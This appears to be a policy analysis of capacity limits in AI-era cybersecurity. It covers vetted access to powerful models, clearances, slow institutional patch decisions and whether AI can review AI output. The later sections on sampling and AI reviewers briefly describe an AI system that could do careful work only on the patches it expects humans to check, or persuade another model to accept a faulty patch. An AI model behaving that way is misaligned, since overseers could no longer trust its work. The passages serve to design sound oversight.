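AI companies now run their own vetting systems. The 50 or so partners that joined Project Glasswing in April 2026 were mostly US companies, according to The Manila Times' *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model* (2026). In June Anthropic announced about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, which had to meet its security requirements before getting access. People familiar with the expansion said it would include the European Union's cybersecurity body, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). If so, a public agency serving the whole EU had to wait about two months longer for access than the first companies.

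Anthropic chose organizations whose software could affect very large numbers of people if attacked. This was a sensible way to ration access, but it left out most defenders. Anthropic estimates in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers will likely need the most advanced tools. Even if the number is only 200,000, the first 200 partners made up 0.1% of that group.

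The company has since widened access through its Cyber Verification Program, which loosens the safeguards that block hacking-related requests. The program originally had one access level and covered only weaker models. Since October it has had three, all of which include Mythos models. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Level | Permitted work | Who may apply | Users per organization | Target for a decision |
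|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Checking flaws, analyzing malware, responding to attacks | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized simulated attacks, writing exploits | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access must show a government photo ID and describe their security work, and may have to take a live selfie. Red Team Access also requires background checks on staff and evidence of testing work, such as professional certifications or credit for a published vulnerability. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

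These decisions can take two days, while a clearance takes eight months, partly because Anthropic asks for much less evidence. It can accept less because it normally keeps records of what approved users do and can withdraw access at any time. Someone who misuses the model may be caught after a few requests, while a spy with a clearance may copy documents for years. But Anthropic also learns less about applicants than a clearance investigation would. An ID confirms who an applicant is and a certification confirms that they can break into systems, but neither is good evidence of what they intend.

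The rules exclude some capable people. An independent researcher can't get Red Team Access, however experienced. A small testing firm without a recognized credential must have been in business for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. A security firm needs separate approval before it can use the program for clients, which matters for small businesses and hospitals that have no security team of their own. In an earlier version of its guidance, Anthropic expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

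Anthropic attributes the longer wait for Red Team Access to high demand. The company doesn't publish how many applications it receives or how many people review them, so the wait is only modest evidence of a staff shortage. But it suggests that private vetting can also develop queues, especially when a decision requires more than an identity check.

OpenAI has a similar scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. On April 30 it restricted its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders, according to AppSec Santa (2026), a software security site. The site also gives a first-hand account of being blocked by Claude one morning and approved by Anthropic that afternoon. One case is not enough to establish the average wait, but it is consistent with the two-day target for defensive work.

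Another approach avoids vetting most users. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run the model in the background and return only a defined result, such as a suggested patch. A hospital's security team could then benefit from the model without being able to ask it for an attack. Someone on the team would still need to approve the patch, so this approach eases the shortage of trusted users but adds work for reviewers.

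### Cleared staff at AI companies and testing bodies

Little is public about how many people at AI companies or in government AI testing bodies hold security clearances. The companies and testing bodies do exchange sensitive material, as when Anthropic and OpenAI reported unpublished weaknesses in encryption. Someone on each side must have permission to discuss such material, but these exchanges alone don't show whether too few people have it.

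Like other contractors, an AI company that wants to clear more staff for US government work needs a government sponsor and an approved place to work. Each Top Secret clearance then takes eight months, on the latest average. Researchers who aren't US citizens can't use temporary eligibility to start sooner. These rules make a shortage of cleared staff plausible, particularly of researchers who understand both AI and a classified field such as nuclear weapons. Better evidence would be the number of cleared evaluators at each testing body, or cases in which a safety test had to wait for a clearance.

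### Insider risk

The case for faster vetting is strong because the delay mostly affects people whom the government will eventually approve. Of 1,000 people who apply for a Top Secret clearance, about 980 would pass at the overall approval rate. If each of those 980 waits 243 days, their waits add up to about 650 years, although many can do unclassified work in the meantime.

However, a 98% approval rate doesn't show that the checks are unnecessary. The figure includes reinvestigations of people who had already passed, and people with something serious to hide may never apply because they expect investigators to find it. One spy can also do more damage than hundreds of honest analysts can repair.

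Suppose each person with access to a secret has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then

1 − 0.999^n

where *n* is the number of people. With 50 people it is about 5%, with 200 it is 18%, and with 1,000 it is 63%. The benefit of adding people doesn't grow in the same way. If 50 reviewers can already handle all the work, the next 150 add risk and almost nothing else. If thousands of serious findings are waiting, the same 150 may prevent far more harm than they are likely to cause.

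The threat of foreign espionage is real, though its size is uncertain. GAO (2026) reports that in 2023 DCSA reviewed thousands of incidents in which foreign entities had probably tried to illegally obtain classified information and technology from industry. Vetting files are also valuable to spies because they record people's debts and foreign contacts. In 2015, two breaches of government systems exposed the files of over 22 million people. A larger vetting program creates more files to protect.

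Organizations can add people with less risk if each person sees only a small part of the secret material. Suppose 1,000 reviewers each have access to 10 of 10,000 unpatched flaws. A leak by one reviewer then exposes 10 flaws rather than all 10,000. This works well for checking separate software flaws, because a reviewer rarely needs to know about the others. Domain experts who must compare many results to interpret them, and officials who must decide which threats come first, need broader access and are therefore harder to add safely.

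## Institutions that must decide before a defense takes effect

A security finding protects nobody until someone with authority acts on it, even if it has been confirmed and is in the hands of trusted people. Suppose a hospital's security team has a tested patch for the system that shows nurses their patients' drug doses. Installing the patch means restarting the system, so the flaw stays open until the hospital's managers approve the interruption.

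An institution's decision capacity depends on its ability to carry out decisions as well as make them. A minister can order every department to install a patch tonight, but a department that doesn't know which of its machines run the software can't carry out the order.

Delays at this stage can be long even when the danger is obvious. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalog of flaws that attackers are already using. The newsletter Resilient Cyber cites a 2026 industry report on data breaches, which found that organizations had fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws in that catalog and that the median time to fix one was 43 days. Some of that time goes into testing patches and finding affected machines rather than waiting for a decision.

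### Why more staff helps less

Decisions are harder to divide among staff than a pile of reports, which reviewers can split because each report is a separate job. A company may need approval for a change from its engineers, then its lawyers, then the manager of the affected service. If each takes a week, the decision takes three weeks, and doubling the legal staff saves half a week at best.

An extra analyst can advise the hospital's managers, but the managers are still responsible if the restart harms a patient. They also have a reason to wait, because people will blame them for an outage they caused, while an attack on the unpatched system may never come.

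Decisions take even longer when separate bodies must agree. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, describes intelligence analysts who get results from an AI system in seconds and then wait hours or days for coordination with other agencies, validation of sources or approval of the finished product.

If a group decides by consensus, adding people can make agreement less likely. Suppose each of seven members independently has an 80% chance of accepting a proposal. The chance that all seven accept it is 0.8^7, or 21%, and with nine members it falls to 13%. If only a majority is needed, the seven-member group accepts the proposal 97% of the time. Real colleagues persuade each other, so the difference is usually smaller, but changing the voting rule may still help more than adding two members.

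### The vulnerability database

Besides setting encryption standards, NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, a public list of known software flaws. Its analysts used to try to "enrich" every entry with details such as a severity score and a list of affected products. Security teams use these details to decide which patches to install first.

On April 15, 2026, NIST (2026) announced that it would stop trying to enrich every flaw. It still lists them all, but according to ITPro, it gives priority to flaws in CISA's catalog, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in software that a presidential order defines as critical. NIST aims to enrich those in CISA's catalog within one business day. It also no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the submitting organization has supplied one.

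The reason was the volume of submissions, which rose 263% between 2020 and 2025 and was nearly a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than a year before. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. It therefore moved all unenriched flaws published before March 1, 2026, into a category called "Not Scheduled". NIST's announcement gave no total, but Resilient Cyber puts it at about 29,000. At the 2025 rate, enriching them would take about eight months even if no new flaws arrived.

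Most of this backlog comes from a shortage of reviewers, so it is weaker evidence about decision capacity than it may seem. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," NIST's Harold Booth said in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). But NIST also took about two years after the backlog began in early 2024 to give up its goal of enriching every vulnerability. That single decision removed an obligation NIST had failed to meet even with record-high output.

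A team that can't check everything should start with the most dangerous items, and the backlog contained no flaws from CISA's catalog, so Resilient Cyber is a little harsh in calling the change throwing in the towel. The change mainly burdens the database's users. When an entry lacks a product list or a score, every security team that relies on it has to work out whether the flaw matters, so many organizations repeat work that NIST used to do once.

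### The PHP flaws

PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its developers fixed two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. The PHP Foundation, which pays some of the language's developers, published an unusually frank account of why the fix took so long, *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

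One of them noticed the first signs of trouble in 2024, while fixing a problem that an outside audit had found. The security team worked out several solutions, but each had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs, creating new ways to crash a server, or requiring changes to many extensions that other people maintain. The team made decisions by consensus, struggled to choose between the drawbacks, and feared choosing wrongly. Work on the fix stalled and restarted for months.

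The PHP Foundation calls the delay a "structural failure" and blames both the team's decision process and its lack of resources. The same post asks for support from organizations that depend on PHP, so the foundation has a reason to emphasize resources. Its criticism of the decision process is more convincing because it is embarrassing. The team has begun changing its rules so that a majority can decide.

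The delay was also more reasonable at the time than it looks now, because nobody had yet found a practical way to exploit the problem. On August 11, 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP under an OpenAI program, reported a way to run code on a server. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. This outside research sped up the decision by showing that the danger was real, and the fix immediately became the top priority for the foundation's security staff.

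Even then, the release took another ten weeks. The developers scheduled it for October 22 and planned to keep the flaws secret until then, but their catalog numbers began circulating online around 15:00 UTC on October 20. Threat Landscape's *PHP Core RCEs CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619 Leak Early* (2026) traces the leak to a post on the discussion site Hacker News.

PHP moved the release forward a day. In a notice quoted in Redmond's *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)* (2026), it reserved the right to release even earlier if the details became public or attacks began. The updates came out less than 23 hours after the leak, at 13:40 UTC on October 21, according to EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). Choosing a new date was much easier than choosing a fix, because the fix now existed and further delay was obviously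 risky.

### What website operators did

Thousands of organizations then had to make their own decisions. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had been installed. Many servers ran outdated versions of PHP, and the developers released fixes only for versions 8.2 to 8.5. Moving an old website to a newer version can break it, so this is a bigger decision for its owner than installing a patch.

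Security agencies in Britain, the EU, the US and elsewhere advised organizations that couldn't patch immediately to consider going offline (Alion, 2026, *PHP2Shell漏洞衝擊 維基媒體預防性下線部分系統、Wikipedia一度無法存取*). Websites of the Finnish government, Edinburgh's city council and the Dutch national cybersecurity center went down that day. A British minister told the House of Lords that the government had closed official websites to protect data (McElroy, 2026, *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings*).

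The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took several systems offline as a precaution, and some readers temporarily lost access. It finished its emergency maintenance at 00:30 UTC on October 22, according to EconoTimes' *Wikipedia Outage Reports Top 3,000 During Wikimedia Security Work* (2026). That was about 11 hours after the fix came out, much faster than the 43-day median for critical flaws in CISA's catalog. Institutions can act within a day when a threat is serious, public and a top priority for everyone.

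### How much harm the flaws did

*PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon's security researchers, who found that someone had attempted the attack on one of their decoy servers on October 17, four days before the fix. They also saw several working demonstrations of the attack on October 21, the earliest around 02:00 UTC, about 11 hours after the catalog numbers leaked.

This timing fits an argument by Anil Madhavapeddy, which InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarizes. He says AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, so keeping the details secret gives developers less time than it used to. But the attempt on October 17 came before the public leak, so at least one attacker probably had another source.

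Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports "mass activity" soon after the release, while SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes few successful attacks. Both accounts can be right if attackers tried many servers but broke into few. A security researcher recorded a successful attack on a decoy server by October 24. The security company Dream later reported an apparently Chinese, AI-assisted campaign that had taken control of 25 servers, including some in an environment affiliated with the US government.

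In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the response had been an overreaction. The known damage is small for a flaw in most of the world's websites. The quick patches and closures may have prevented more, but the attack was also hard to carry out in practice. According to an explanation Tsai quotes, the attacker has to hit the same "slot" on the server again, and on a busy site other visitors' requests keep changing the order of the slots. Officials didn't have weeks to study this before deciding. A day offline was a small disruption for most council websites, so the advice looks sensible even if the danger turned out to be modest.

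Someone published another serious PHP flaw two days after the October release. *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that the developers would not issue an emergency patch, and *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reported that the fix was expected in the November 19 updates. That left about four weeks in which attackers knew of the flaw and users had no official fix.

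### The price of speed

The November updates fixed seven critical flaws. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that one of them existed because the October fix for PHP2Shell was incomplete. The leak moved the release forward by only about a day after ten weeks of work, so the fix may have been incomplete because the problem was hard, rather than because of the emergency.

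A run of outages between November 11 and 17, 2026, hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), and included a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration that caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages. But the director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

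One official's explanation for one outage is weak evidence of how often hurried patches cause problems. But hurrying could plausibly cause them, because testing is usually the easiest step to shorten.

Whether an institution should test a patch before installing it depends on how likely an attack is during the wait. Suppose three days of tests would cut the chance that the patch causes a $1 million outage from 2% to 0.5%, which saves $15,000 on average. If an attack would cost $10 million and has a 0.1% chance of happening each day, waiting three days costs $30,000 on average, so the institution should install the patch immediately. If the daily chance is only 0.01%, waiting costs $3,000 and the tests are worth doing. Treating every AI finding as an emergency will therefore cause unnecessary outages, and testing every patch for three days will sometimes give attackers time to strike.

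### The move to quantum-resistant encryption

Switching to encryption that can withstand quantum computers requires many more decisions than a patch does. NIST started looking for suitable methods in 2016 and published its first three standards in August 2024. Governments then set deadlines, most of them years away.

| Who set the deadline | Date | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | January 2027 | Most new equipment for US national security systems supports the new methods |
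| European Union | End of 2030 | High-risk systems have switched |
| Britain | 2028, 2031 and 2035 | Organizations have a plan, then switch their most important systems, then everything |
| White House | 2035 | Federal agencies have removed as much of the risk as feasible |

These dates all come from before the AI discoveries of late 2026, and NIST has since been preparing to retire its older standards earlier.

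The move to quantum-resistant cryptography has been fastest where a few companies can decide for everyone. By October 2025, more than half of the human web traffic through Cloudflare, a large internet company, used quantum-resistant methods to set up secret keys. Browser makers and a few large network operators had turned these methods on without most users noticing. The move to quantum-resistant digital certificates has been much slower, because browser makers, certificate issuers and website operators all have to support them and no group gains much by going first.

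The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test of whether an organization is moving fast enough. Let *x* be the number of years its data must stay secret, *y* the years it needs to switch, and *z* the years until someone can break its present encryption. It has a problem if

x + y > z

because attackers can record encrypted messages now and read them later. A hospital whose records must stay private for 10 years and which needs 8 years to switch is already late if the present encryption will last only 15. The last records it encrypts the old way will be readable three years too soon. An AI discovery can reduce *z* overnight, but *y* depends on budgets, contracts and the life of equipment.

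In early December 2026, US officials urged organizations to switch faster because of unpublished discoveries about encryption now in use, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency considers these discoveries separate from Anthropic's lattice results.

The distinction matters because the two pieces of news could lead organizations to opposite decisions. The lattice attack concerned the kind of mathematics behind the new standards, so a manager who confused the two might conclude that the replacements were unsafe and postpone the switch. The unpublished discoveries concern the encryption that the manager would be replacing. Most organizations can't examine those discoveries, so they have to rely largely on the word of officials when deciding how much time and money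 to spend.

### A vaccine decision in three weeks

Some important decisions happen quickly. Pfizer and BioNTech asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for emergency authorization of their COVID-19 vaccine on November 20, 2020. The agency's outside advisers met on December 10 and voted 17 to 4 in favor, with one abstention. The FDA authorized the vaccine the next day, three weeks after the application. A standard review of a new product usually takes about ten months.

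Much of the preparation was done before the application arrived. In June the FDA had told manufacturers that a vaccine should be at least 50% effective, and in October it had asked for a median of at least two months of follow-up after the final dose. Officials therefore didn't have to argue in December over how much evidence was enough. An existing law allowed them to authorize a product in an emergency before it met the requirements for full approval. The government had ordered 100 million doses in July. Vaccinations outside trials began on December 14.

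Strong evidence also made the decision easier. In a trial with about 44,000 participants, the vaccine was 95% effective, far above the minimum. Officials might have needed much longer to decide if it had been 52% effective.

The case shows that careful institutions can decide quickly, but it is weaker evidence about how they would cope with a large volume of AI-designed countermeasures. The vaccine was one of a handful of products that had the whole government's attention. An agency that can decide on one vaccine in three weeks might not be able to decide on 50 in a year.

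### Which decisions machines could make

Institutions can also raise decision capacity by letting machines make some decisions. Another opinion article in The Cipher Brief proposes rules that distinguish reversible actions from irreversible ones, and contained effects from effects that can spread. Under such rules, an AI system could disconnect a laptop that seems infected, because someone can reconnect it a few minutes later. A person would still decide whether to erase the laptop or publish the details of a flaw.

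Under Amdahl's law, however much AI shortens the work before a decision, the whole process takes at least as long as a person needs to decide. According to an industry tracker cited in The Cipher Brief, the average time from a flaw's publication to the first observed attack fell below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. The article concludes that defenders who keep full human control are certain to lose to an opponent operating at machine speed.

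Removing human approval would do little to speed up fixes at most organizations unless the rest of the process sped up too. If an organization takes 43 days to fix a flaw, a manager's ten-minute approval is a tiny part of the delay. The case for removing approval is much stronger during an attack, when an intruder may copy a database before anyone on the night shift has read the alert.

A second argument for delegation is that people sometimes approve work they can't really review. The Cipher Brief article cites a Microsoft program, exposed by ProPublica in 2025, in which engineers in China maintained cloud systems for the US government. Americans with less technical skill entered the engineers' changes, often without understanding them. This kind of approval adds delay but little safety. The article recommends either slowing or narrowing the work until a person can really review it, or admitting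 that the machine decides and designing the controls accordingly.

The main objection is that people often can't tell beforehand whether an action is reversible. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Withdrawing the update was easy, but it didn't fix those computers, and someone had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines canceled thousands of flights.

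A rough calculation shows why this uncertainty matters. Suppose an AI system makes a mistake in a share *e* of cases, undoing a mistake costs *c*, and a share *u* of mistakes turn out to be irreversible and cost a further *L*. Letting the system act at once is worthwhile if waiting for a person would cost more than

e × (c + u × L)

per case. (This assumes that the person would make no mistakes.) With a 1% error rate, $1,000 to undo a mistake and $1 million for an irreversible one, the expected cost is $110 if 1% of mistakes are irreversible and $1,010 if 10% are. If waiting costs $500 per case, the machine should act in the first situation but not in the second. Defenders can measure the error rate by testing the system, but they may learn the share of irreversible mistakes only from accidents.

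The damage also depends on how many machines a mistake affects at once. Mistakenly disconnecting every computer in a hospital could stop operations, even if each takes only a minute to reconnect, whereas losing one is a nuisance. Limiting how many machines a system may change per hour would contain such errors. CrowdStrike now does something similar, releasing in stages the kind of update that caused its outage. But the last computers to be updated stay unprotected for longer, while attackers can already study the update.

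## Whether AI can do the checking itself

The most serious objection to the thesis is that AI can clear the backlog it creates. In Anthropic's open-source scans, Claude produces about 640 candidates a week and outside firms review about 190. If a second copy of Claude reviewed the other 450, the queue would stop growing without anyone hiring more reviewers.

There are three ways to save reviewers' time. A computer can confirm some results mechanically, leaving people very little to read. An AI model can review the work with the kind of judgment a person would use. Or people can check only some items, chosen at random or by risk, and accept the rest unread.

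### Proofs that a computer can check

Mechanical checking works best in mathematics. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is checked exhaustively down to the basic rules of logic. This takes far too many steps to do by hand. In Lean, the proof language used for the lattice and Yang–Mills results, a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each step. Readers don't have to trust the author, because the kernel checks a careless or dishonest proof the same way it checks any other.

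Until recently, formal proofs were extremely slow to write. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack balls, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In August 2026, Claude wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. According to Anthropic, people wrote only one line of the Lean code, which stated the theorem.

In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that there was no paper and that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Someone who read one line of the code every ten seconds, 40 hours a week, would need about 23 years. The maintainers of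 Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

1. The formal statement in Mathlib really is the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles without errors, which dozens of people confirmed.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly the statement in Mathlib. Two independent tools compared them.
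4. The proof is valid. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

The last three checks needed a lot of computing power but little mathematical judgment. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes using Claude Code to run similar checks on university servers. These checks covered all 175,187 files and finished without errors on November 21.

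Only the first check needs people, because a kernel can't check whether a formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Certification took only a day largely because experts had vetted the formal statement before Alpöge released the proof.

### What people still have to confirm

Formal statements are easy to get wrong. Xena gives a short example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. But the natural numbers in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the example is false.

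That mistake would do little harm, because nobody can prove a false statement. A true statement that is weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, as with OpenAI's first formal theorem about Yang–Mills theory. OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code in October, and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who hears that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it does.

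Some statements take much more work to check than others. The company Axiom recently announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. About 5,600 lines of definitions must be right for the formal statement to mean what it is intended to mean. Those lines are only about 2% of the code the statement draws on, but as of November, Xena's author had not yet met anyone who had carefully checked the most intricate definitions.

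The checking software can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean accept an invalid proof. Lean's developers have fixed the bug. Using several independently written checkers, as in the Riemann case, protects against such bugs because an invalid proof would have to exploit a flaw in every checker.

Certification also doesn't explain why a theorem is true. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof, written with three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by November 22 and still relied on 13 unproved assumptions that it took from the Lean code or left for later. Defenders can often do without an explanation. If a bank has a proof that its payment software never pays the same invoice twice, it doesn't need to understand the proof, but someone there has to know what counts as the same invoice.

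### Proofs and crashes in software

Programmers can prove things about software in the same way. An AI system has converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that compressing and then decompressing a file under a gigabyte returns the original. The theorem covers only files that the library compressed. An attacker can send a malformed file instead, so a security engineer would have to notice the gap and ask for a second theorem.

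Most software has no such proofs, and the nearest equivalent is a crash that anyone can reproduce. The finder supplies an input, and a script runs the program on it inside an isolated machine. If the program crashes, the defect is real regardless of who reported it. At one minute per test, a single computer could test a week's 640 candidates in under 11 hours, provided each came with a suitable input.

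This test can confirm a flaw but can't rule one out, because the program may not crash if the script uses the wrong settings. A patch that blocks one crashing input may also leave the underlying flaw open to a slightly different one.

A reproducible crash is also weak evidence of severity, which depends on how people install and use the program. Most of the real defects that OSS Scanner found in curl weren't vulnerabilities. An AI system that could inspect a company's network might judge severity well for that company, but severity would be harder to judge for a library that thousands of unknown users install in different ways.

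### AI as a reviewer

When a result has no mechanical test, an AI reviewer must use judgment. The best evidence that such review can save human time without losing accuracy comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram (a breast X-ray).

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI. The AI scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists spot suspicious areas. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

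| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed after a clear screening, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The trial mainly tested whether using AI would lead to more interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a rate up to 20% higher than with standard reading. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI may therefore not have reduced interval cancers, but it probably didn't increase them by more than 20%.

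*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists did 44.3% less screen reading with AI. The saving can't exceed 50% if a person reads every examination at least once, so 44.3% implies that about 11% of the examinations still had two readers.

The same saving would not be enough for Anthropic's program. It would raise the outside firms' capacity from 190 candidates a week to about 340, but Claude produces 640. To keep up, the firms would have to cut human time per candidate by 70%, which would be hard unless AI made the final judgment on many candidates.

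AI already does the checking for some medical tests. Sánchez describes a system that looks for eye disease without a specialist checking its results. In a trial in 900 people with diabetes, the system caught 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease, which met the standard agreed with the US regulator.

An AI's mistakes are often easier to measure in medical screening than in other defensive work, because doctors eventually learn about many of the cancers that screening missed. A company may never learn that its AI reviewer dismissed a real flaw unless someone exploits it. Tumors also don't change their appearance to fool a particular model, as attackers can with malicious code.

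### Checking a random sample

People can also save time by reading only part of the output. Suppose an AI system has written and approved 10,000 patches, and a team carefully reviews 300 chosen at random. At four hours each, this takes 1,200 hours instead of 40,000. The table gives the chance that the sample includes at least one bad patch.

| Bad patches among the 10,000 | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
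|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 95% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% |

If the team finds no bad patches in the sample, it can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of all the patches are bad, but there could still be nearly 100 bad ones. If a single patch contains a deliberate back door, the team will probably miss it, because it would have to check 9,500 patches to have a 95% chance of including that one. Sampling is therefore useful for measuring common, moderate errors but not for preventing a rare disaster.

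These calculations assume that reviewers recognize every bad patch they read. If they overlook a particular kind of flaw, checking a larger sample won't reveal it. The AI system must also be unable to predict which patches people will check, or it could do careful work only on those.

Anthropic could sample the queue now to estimate how much of the backlog is worth checking, since its true positive rate of 94.2% may not hold for the candidates still waiting. The firms could check a random sample of 300 in less than two weeks at their usual pace. If 80% of the sample proved real, the rate for the whole queue would probably be between about 75% and 85%.

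### Checking the riskiest items

The alternative is to check only the items ranked most dangerous, which works only as well as the ranking does. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* looked back at mammograms with known outcomes. The newer version of the AI gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, but to only 44.5% of the interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Checking only the examinations with the highest score would therefore have left out more than half of the interval cancers.

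Some interval cancers may not have been visible at screening, so no ranking could have found them all. But the gap also suggests that a ranking is most reliable for problems that people already know how to find. A new kind of software flaw could get a low score because it doesn't look like earlier ones.

The Swedish trial limited this risk by having a radiologist read every examination. A security team with too few people for that could check all the highest-risk findings and a random sample of the others. If 3% of the sampled low-risk findings proved serious, the team would know that its ranking placed many serious findings too low.

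The study also compared two versions of the same AI. The older version gave the highest score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. The newer version did better, but because accuracy can change between versions, an organization has to measure an AI reviewer's accuracy again after each update. Anthropic and OpenAI replace their models every few months, much faster than researchers can run a trial like the Swedish one.

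### When two checks fail together

Having a second AI check the first can be very effective. Suppose an AI system makes mistakes in 10% of its outputs, and in tests a reviewing model misses 10% of mistakes. Of 1,000 outputs, 100 are wrong. If the reviewer's failures are independent of the first system's, the reviewer catches 90 of these mistakes and misses 10, so 1% of all outputs contain undetected mistakes.

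But the reviewer's 10% miss rate may come from tests on other kinds of mistakes. If the reviewer has the same blind spots as the first system, it could miss all 100 mistakes, leaving 10% of outputs wrong and undetected. If half of the mistakes come from a shared blind spot, the reviewer misses those 50 and 5 of the other 50, so 5.5% of outputs are undetected mistakes. Adding two more reviewers with the same blind spot would lower this only to about 5%, whereas three fully independent reviewers would reduce it to 0.01%.

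AI reviewers may not be independent of the agents they check, because they could be copies of the same model or have learned from similar data by similar methods. Choosing models from different companies may help less than expected. *CogGym* (2026), which compares AI models with people on published psychology experiments, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to do badly on the same experiments. This is only indirect evidence about reviewers, because the task was to match human judgments, not to review work.

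A mix of checking methods is probably a better safeguard. One model's argument may lead another to accept a faulty patch, but it won't affect whether the program still crashes in a test. Human reviewers also have blind spots, but some of these are likely to differ from the AI's.

### Consistency

Even without shared blind spots, an AI reviewer can give different answers to nearly identical questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a photo have no steam rising from them. The questions came in sets of four closely related versions.

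On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When the researchers required correct answers every time, across repeated tries and related versions, the average fell to 85.8%. Visual questions accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had got wrong, so error rates on ordinary work may well be lower.

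Inconsistent mistakes are easier to deal with than consistent ones. The same five models got at least one right answer on every set of related questions, so they seldom lacked the ability altogether. If a reviewer errs 3% of the time at random, asking it three times and taking the majority answer cuts the error rate to about 0.3%, which takes more computing power but no human time.

Attackers can use repetition too. If an AI reviewer wrongly approves 3% of malicious code changes, an attacker who submits 20 slightly different versions has a 46% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the attempts are independent. A defender can block someone after a few rejected attempts, but this works only if the attacker can't easily come back under another name.

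### People who trust the AI too much

People often accept AI advice without testing it, which can weaken the safeguard of having a person make the final check. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 participants reasoning puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. Some could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set up to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly.

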